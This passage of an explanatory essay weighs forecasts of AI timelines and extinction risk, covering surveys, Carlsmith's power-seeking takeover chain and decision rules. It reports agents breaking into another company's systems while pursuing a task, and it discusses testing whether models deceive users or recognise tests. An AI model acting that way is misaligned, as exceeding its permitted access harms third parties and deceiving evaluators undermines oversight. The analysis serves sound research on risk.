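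A reader who weights the two sides equally still has to choose between a linear and a logarithmic pool. Suppose the panel would give a 3% chance of expert-level AI before 2028, and take 50% as the middle of the AI Futures range. The linear pool gives 26% and the logarithmic pool 15%. The linear pool seems more suitable here because the two sides disagree about how AI progress works, and the truth need not lie between their views.

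### When revisions should lower confidence

A forecaster who often changes a predicted date may be learning quickly or may have had a poor model. To tell which, someone can run the old model on the new data, which shows what the evidence changed, and the new model on the old data, which shows what the revised model changed. In November the AI Futures Project ran its old model on the new data and found that the model had given the result a very low probability. The April update listed the causes of its change but did not report how much each one contributed.

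People also revise forecasts by thinking again. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first said his timelines were between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, then reconsidered and moved towards slightly longer ones. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Such changes are no reason to criticise forecasters, but their stated ranges should be wide enough to include them.

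Probability theory limits how large revisions should be. For a forecaster who updates consistently,

variance now = expected variance later + variance of the change in the mean.

A forecaster can't expect their mean date to move by more than their present uncertainty about the date. If the mean typically moves by nine months each quarter, and the changes are independent, it will typically have moved by 18 months after a year. A standard deviation of 12 months stated at the start of that year was therefore too small, even if every change was a sensible response to new data.

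The same equation implies that uncertainty should shrink on average. The AI Futures Project also expects this, but points out that uncertainty could grow if automation turns out to be further away, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years. So a range that widens after a surprise isn't evidence of a mistake.

The direction of the revisions is weaker evidence. All three of the project's updates in 2026 brought its dates forward, but three independent revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and its dates had moved later in 2025. The repeated repairs to the model are a better reason for doubt. Each repair shows that the previous range left out an error, so the next range should allow for errors nobody has found yet.

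It is hard to judge in advance how far to adjust a forecast for doubts about the model behind it. In 2025 the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland distrusted it enough to put his own median at 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to reach the more advanced researcher milestone in 2027, a year before the model's date for the coder, which he had considered too early.

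## The probability that AI causes human extinction

A forecast of when AI will automate research will eventually prove right or wrong, but nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour a 1% forecast over a 30% forecast by only about 1.4 to 1. Evaluators also can't run the event many times and count how often extinction occurs, as they can count leaks when testing an agent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but it would apply to current AI and not to the future systems people worry about.

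People who work on AI state probabilities of human extinction despite the uncertainty. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

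### What experts and superforecasters predict

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the spread of answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
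| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 5th percentile of all participants' estimates was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

Participants had four months to persuade each other and incentives to do so. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They point out that this would be puzzling if both sides were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirmation when the risk of being proved wrong is remote. In support of the second explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried others were.

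The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the forecasts of existential catastrophe made by 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon harm would come and how severe it would be, rather than whether AI could do great harm.

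Newer surveys cover different outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that its expert panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are upper limits on those experts' probability of extinction from AI by 2100, provided that extinction would come quickly.

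Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, asked nearly the same question as the researchers in 2023, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, but people who attend such events are not typical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn them, and a survey taken once can't separate the two effects.

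Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey assigned three versions of the question at random, and all three had medians of 5% or 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but all three versions let people answer with a round percentage. In another survey, many respondents evidently had no stable number in mind. *A major flaw* (2025) reports that the median probability of extinction by 2100 in that survey was 5% when people gave a percentage and about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of "1 in X".

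### Multiplying conditional probabilities

A forecaster can make an estimate easier to examine by breaking it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. The term covers permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

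| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% | 14% |
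| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which requires only small changes to the probabilities of individual steps. Adding 15 percentage points to each of the third, fourth and fifth steps raises the product to 12%, and subtracting 15 points from each lowers it to 1.5%. Few people could say with confidence which set of numbers is right.

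The method can give too low an answer if the forecaster forgets that the probabilities are conditional. The fifth step's probability assumes that developers have already built AI they could not align and deployed it anyway, and that it has done enormous damage. A forecaster who imagines today's cautious companies instead will put it too low. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, which can make a large difference. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) matches the superforecasters' 0.38% using one component of 20% and three of 10%. Multiplied in a single chain, these give 0.02%, but they give 0.38% if two of the 10% components are alternative routes, either of which is enough.

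The answer can also be too high if the chain leaves out a necessary event, such as every government failing to react after the damage in the fourth step. If there is a 50% chance that governments would react in time, and the fifth step doesn't already account for this, including it halves the total. A detailed story can also make each step seem more likely than it is.

Even when a forecast uses the right steps, reducing it to a single product hides how uncertain each factor is. Suppose a forecast depends on two factors, and each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If they are independent, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with a mean of 25% and a median of 9%. If they are always both high or both low, the mean is 41%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the mean is misleading in such cases, and finds it more likely than not that the risk of catastrophe is below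 3%. But a single decision based on expected harm depends on the mean. The spread matters because research into which case we are in could be very valuable.

### Whether such estimates can inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

- Past cases can supply a base rate, as they do for car insurance. But AI extinction has no reference class. Candidates such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
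- A tested theory can supply a probability for something nobody has seen. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to an impact large enough to threaten humanity. AI has no comparable theory.
- A good track record can justify trusting a forecaster's judgement. But skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and the tournament's participants showed no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

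They add that track records can't be used to identify people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

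This part of their argument is weakened by its assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, much of the luck cancels out, as it does when two AI models take the same test. About 140,000 questions are then enough to tell the forecasters apart with the logarithmic score, or about 1,400 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Someone who kept giving 1% to one-in-a-million events would look wrong after about 300 of them had failed to happen. The main obstacle is the lack of a reference class, since nobody has hundreds of resolved questions that resemble AI extinction.

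The strongest reply is that governments can't avoid the question by refusing to state a number, because their decisions imply one. Under the cost-loss rule, a policy is worth its cost when p > C/(eL), where p is the probability of extinction, C is the policy's cost, e is the fraction of the risk it removes, and L is the loss. For illustration, valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million makes the loss $8,000 trillion. A research programme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth paying for if p is above 0.00125%, or one in 80,000. A government that accepts these figures and refuses to pay is acting as though the risk is smaller than that. A researcher commenting on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus concludes that analysts should work out such thresholds first, since probabilities of doom matter only for particular decisions.

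The reply shows that doing nothing is not neutral, but it does not show that anyone's estimate is accurate. A decision reveals only whether the decision-maker's estimate is above or below a threshold, and only if they choose by expected value. Whether the disagreement over p matters depends on the threshold. Both the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% are hundreds of times higher than the research programme requires. But a slowdown that costs $20 trillion and halves the risk is worth it only if p is above 0.5%, so it is justified at the experts' median and not at the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the numbers matter most for decisions like this one.

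Narayanan and Kapoor's central objection is also partly political. They hold that a government must justify restricting people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people could not reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a serious principle, but statistics cannot establish it, and it is less persuasive if delay could cause irreversible harm. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this.

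Another reader also pointed out that policymakers need to know how an action would change the risk. A forecaster might say 0.38% because they expect strict regulation, and citing that forecast as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. Forecasters should therefore give one probability with the policy and another without it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that did this for smaller catastrophes, such as those that kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but only five if people took practical precautions.

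### Testing parts of the argument

Nobody can test extinction, but some steps in the argument that AI will cause it lead to observable predictions. Barrett and colleagues say analysts can therefore tie theoretical arguments to evidence even when nobody can measure the risk directly, and they tried this on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares claim, for instance, that the goals developers specify in training will not be the ones that matter in a more capable system, and that engineers can't inspect what such a system is planning. Researchers can look for early signs of both problems in existing models.

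An observation supports a hypothesis only if the observation is less likely under rival hypotheses. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to solve a problem. One hypothesis is that capable agents tend to seek power whatever their task. A rival is that they pursue the assigned task too single-mindedly but stop once they finish it. If the break-in had a 60% chance under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, it would raise the probability of the first only from 20% to 23%. If agents instead kept collecting passwords and computing power after completing their task, and this had a 30% chance under the first hypothesis and 3% under the second, the probability of the first would rise from 20% to 71%.

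However, confirming one step does little to raise the probability of the conclusion. If evidence raised Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 90%, his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.1%. Evidence against a necessary step can change the total much more. If the fourth step fell to 5%, the total would fall to 0.4%. This may help explain why the sceptics and the concerned group expected the answer to a testable short-term question to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

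Evidence against a step is also easier to explain away. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis H alone. They need auxiliary assumptions A to get from the hypothesis to an observation O:

(H and A) → O, so if O does not occur, then either H or A is false.

Suppose H is the hypothesis that a model would deceive its users when it had something to gain, and A is the assumption that a certain test would reveal this. If the model passes the test, H and A cannot both be true, but logic does not determine which one to give up. Someone worried about AI can say that the model recognised the test, or that only more capable models will deceive people. If the model fails, a sceptic can say that the scenario was artificial. Any of these explanations may be true.

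Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change confidence in H, the hypothesis that the model is deceptive, and in A, the assumption about the test. Suppose H has a 50% probability, an honest model passes 90% of the time, and a deceptive model always passes if A is false and never passes if A is true. If the evaluators gave A a 90% probability beforehand, a pass lowers H from 50% to 10%. If they gave A only 40%, a pass lowers H only to 40%. The pass also lowers A, from 90% to 81% in the first case and from 40% to 24% in the second. Someone who keeps rejecting unwelcome results should therefore trust the test less each time, including when it gives results they like.

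Evaluators can check separately whether a test catches deception. For example, they could train a model to deceive, see whether the test catches it, and ask people who disagree about extinction risk to agree beforehand on what a pass would show. This would reduce doubt about the test but not remove it, because a model trained to deceive may behave differently from one that learned to do so by itself.

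### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. In a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

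P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The argument provides only P(X | A), so the other terms have to come from elsewhere. The 2% in the table is an assumption about the probability that the remaining evidence would support if the argument is flawed.

| Probability the argument gives | Corrected, if 99% likely to be sound | Corrected, if 80% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.02% | 0.4% |
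| 0.38% | 0.40% | 0.70% |
| 5% | 4.97% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 98% | 80% |

The correction matters most for very low estimates. If the risk is one in a million according to an argument that has a 1% chance of being flawed, the corrected estimate is about 200 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and his co-authors were thinking of reassurances that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. The same correction also lowers high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and a reader who thought his argument had a 50% chance of being sound would put the risk at about 50%.

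Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. The table's 2% risk if the argument is flawed is indeed a guess. If it were 0.01%, the one-in-a-million estimate with a 1% chance of a flaw would only roughly double. The formula therefore can't produce a trustworthy final number, but it can show that anyone who claims a one-in-a-million risk must be nearly certain of the argument or have other strong reasons to think the risk is tiny.

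### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Some people decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and still others said people know far too little to estimate it.

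Imprecise probability gives the third group a way to say what they do know. The statistician Peter Walley developed the leading version in a 1991 book. He defined lower and upper probabilities by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens. Someone with a lower probability of 10% and an upper probability of 80% would pay up to 10 cents for the ticket and sell it for 80 cents or more. Between those prices they would neither buy nor sell. (A ticket on extinction would be worthless to the winner, so there the bets are only a way to define the terms.)

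Someone with a range of probabilities updates it by applying Bayes' rule to every probability within it. If the range runs from 0.38% to 3%, and new evidence is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the new range is 1.1% to 8.5%. This is hardly any narrower in relative terms, since the top of the range was about 7.9 times the bottom and is now about 7.5 times.

In a 2010 paper, *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga objected that ranges permit foolish sequences of choices. He imagined a person considering two bets on a hypothesis H, one immediately after the other.

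| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability for H will accept at least one, because A is favourable if H is less than 60% likely and B is favourable if H is more than 40% likely. Someone whose range for H runs from 10% to 80% may refuse A because H might be likely, then refuse B because H might be unlikely, and so miss the guaranteed $5. A regulator could do the same by rejecting restrictions on the grounds that AI may be safe and rejecting investment in AI on the grounds that it may be dangerous.

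One reply is that the person should judge the two bets together as a plan. Accepting both is better than refusing both at every probability in the range, so a sensible person would rule out refusing both. Elga answers that by the time the second bet arrives, the first is over and can't change what the second is worth. Defenders respond that people can have good reason to stick to a plan. Another reply is that the theory permits the refusals but doesn't require them. Both replies seem adequate for a government that can review its policies together, but less so for agencies that each decide alone. Elga's argument also doesn't show how to choose the single number, and a person who picks one arbitrarily avoids refusing both bets without knowing any more about H.

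*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a related method that records ignorance separately. In its example, three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is the share of sides that the evidence supports, 1/6, and Plausibility is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, 4/6. The difference is ignorance about the three hidden sides. Lohn shows that two people who both put the risk of extinction at 25% can mean very different things. One may be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, while the other may have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

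Asking experts separately for the evidence for and against catastrophe would be useful whatever mathematics is used to analyse their answers. Combining those answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The most common rule gives a combined Belief of 32% if the rest of their judgement is ignorance, but 4.2% if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can also change the answer, and that some rules lead to paradoxes.

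### Rating the knowledge behind a number

A simpler approach is to keep the probability and rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues recommend four criteria that the risk scientists Roger Flage and Terje Aven published in 2009: how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data exists, whether experts agree and how well people understand the phenomenon. The table applies these criteria to two of the claims in these cases.

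| | An agent that solved 70 of 100 randomly chosen tasks will solve 61% to 79% of similar ones | AI will cause extinction by 2100 with a probability of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | 100 direct observations | None of the event itself |
| Agreement among experts | Broad | From about one in a million to 37% |
| Understanding | Good enough to predict new results | No tested model |
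| Strength of knowledge | Strong | Weak |

An estimate with a weak rating is as likely to be too low as too high. It may still reflect careful work, since Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment can rest on weak knowledge when better data doesn't exist. Decision-makers can use the rating to judge how easily new evidence could change the estimate, and so whether to prefer policies that are easy to reverse, but the rating doesn't determine which policy they should choose.

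### Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies, and current methods of building AI are either safe or dangerous. The payoffs below are invented and measure total benefit to society.

| Policy | Methods are safe | Methods are dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
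| Require strong safeguards | 90 | −30 | −30 | 30 |
| Pause development | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A policy's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of danger is 0.38%, continuing is best, with an expected payoff of 95.8 against 89.5 for safeguards. At 3%, safeguards are best, with 86.4 against 67 for continuing. The two policies have equal expected payoffs at about 1%. Safeguards are better than the pause unless the probability exceeds 62.5%, so people who disagree about whether it is 0.38% or 3% can still agree not to pause.

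Expected value is hard to use when a possible loss is enormous. If extinction counts as −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, safeguards have a higher expected value than continuing without them whenever the probability of danger is above 0.001%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which is the pause. It would choose the pause even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion, which is hard to defend when pausing gives up so much in the more likely case, where there is no danger.

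Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for each possible outcome and selects the policy whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If methods are safe, pausing has a value of 40 and continuing has a value of 100, so pausing has a regret of 60. Here the rule selects safeguards. It counts lost benefits as well as disasters, but adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy with a value of −50 if methods are safe and 40 if they are dangerous. Its own largest regret is 150, but it raises the largest regret from safeguards to 70. The pause stays at 60, so the rule now selects the pause.

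Robust decision making, the approach that Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommended for deep uncertainty, starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts simulate each candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, identify the conditions in which it does badly, revise it to handle them and test it again. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts this with acting on a forecast. He argues that when people disagree about the forecast, that approach leads to gridlock or to plans that fail when the future turns out differently.

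In the example, analysts would vary both how well the safeguards work and how likely danger is. If safeguards prevent half as much of the harm as the table assumes, they are better than continuing only when the probability of danger is above 2%. If they prevent a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 9%. The policy's main weakness is therefore that the safeguards might not work, which researchers can test long before anyone agrees on the probability of extinction. The government could require safeguards now, prepare for a pause and commit to starting it if the safeguards fail certain tests. This plan is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. It is closer still to their reader's amended version, in which the policies should also help if the risk is high.

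Robust decision making still depends on judgement. Analysts have to choose which futures to simulate and decide what counts as doing badly. If they score a policy by the share of simulated futures in which it succeeds, they in effect treat those futures as equally likely. They can also leave out the future that matters most. To reduce that risk, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group keep inventing detailed catastrophes while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

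Mengesha proposes that AI companies and governments file their planned responses to such scenarios in a shared registry, which they could do without agreeing on how likely each scenario is. He cites climate experiments in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing once they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay, partly because they no longer expected others to contribute. Knowing each other's plans in advance could help, although a company might break a promise that became expensive.
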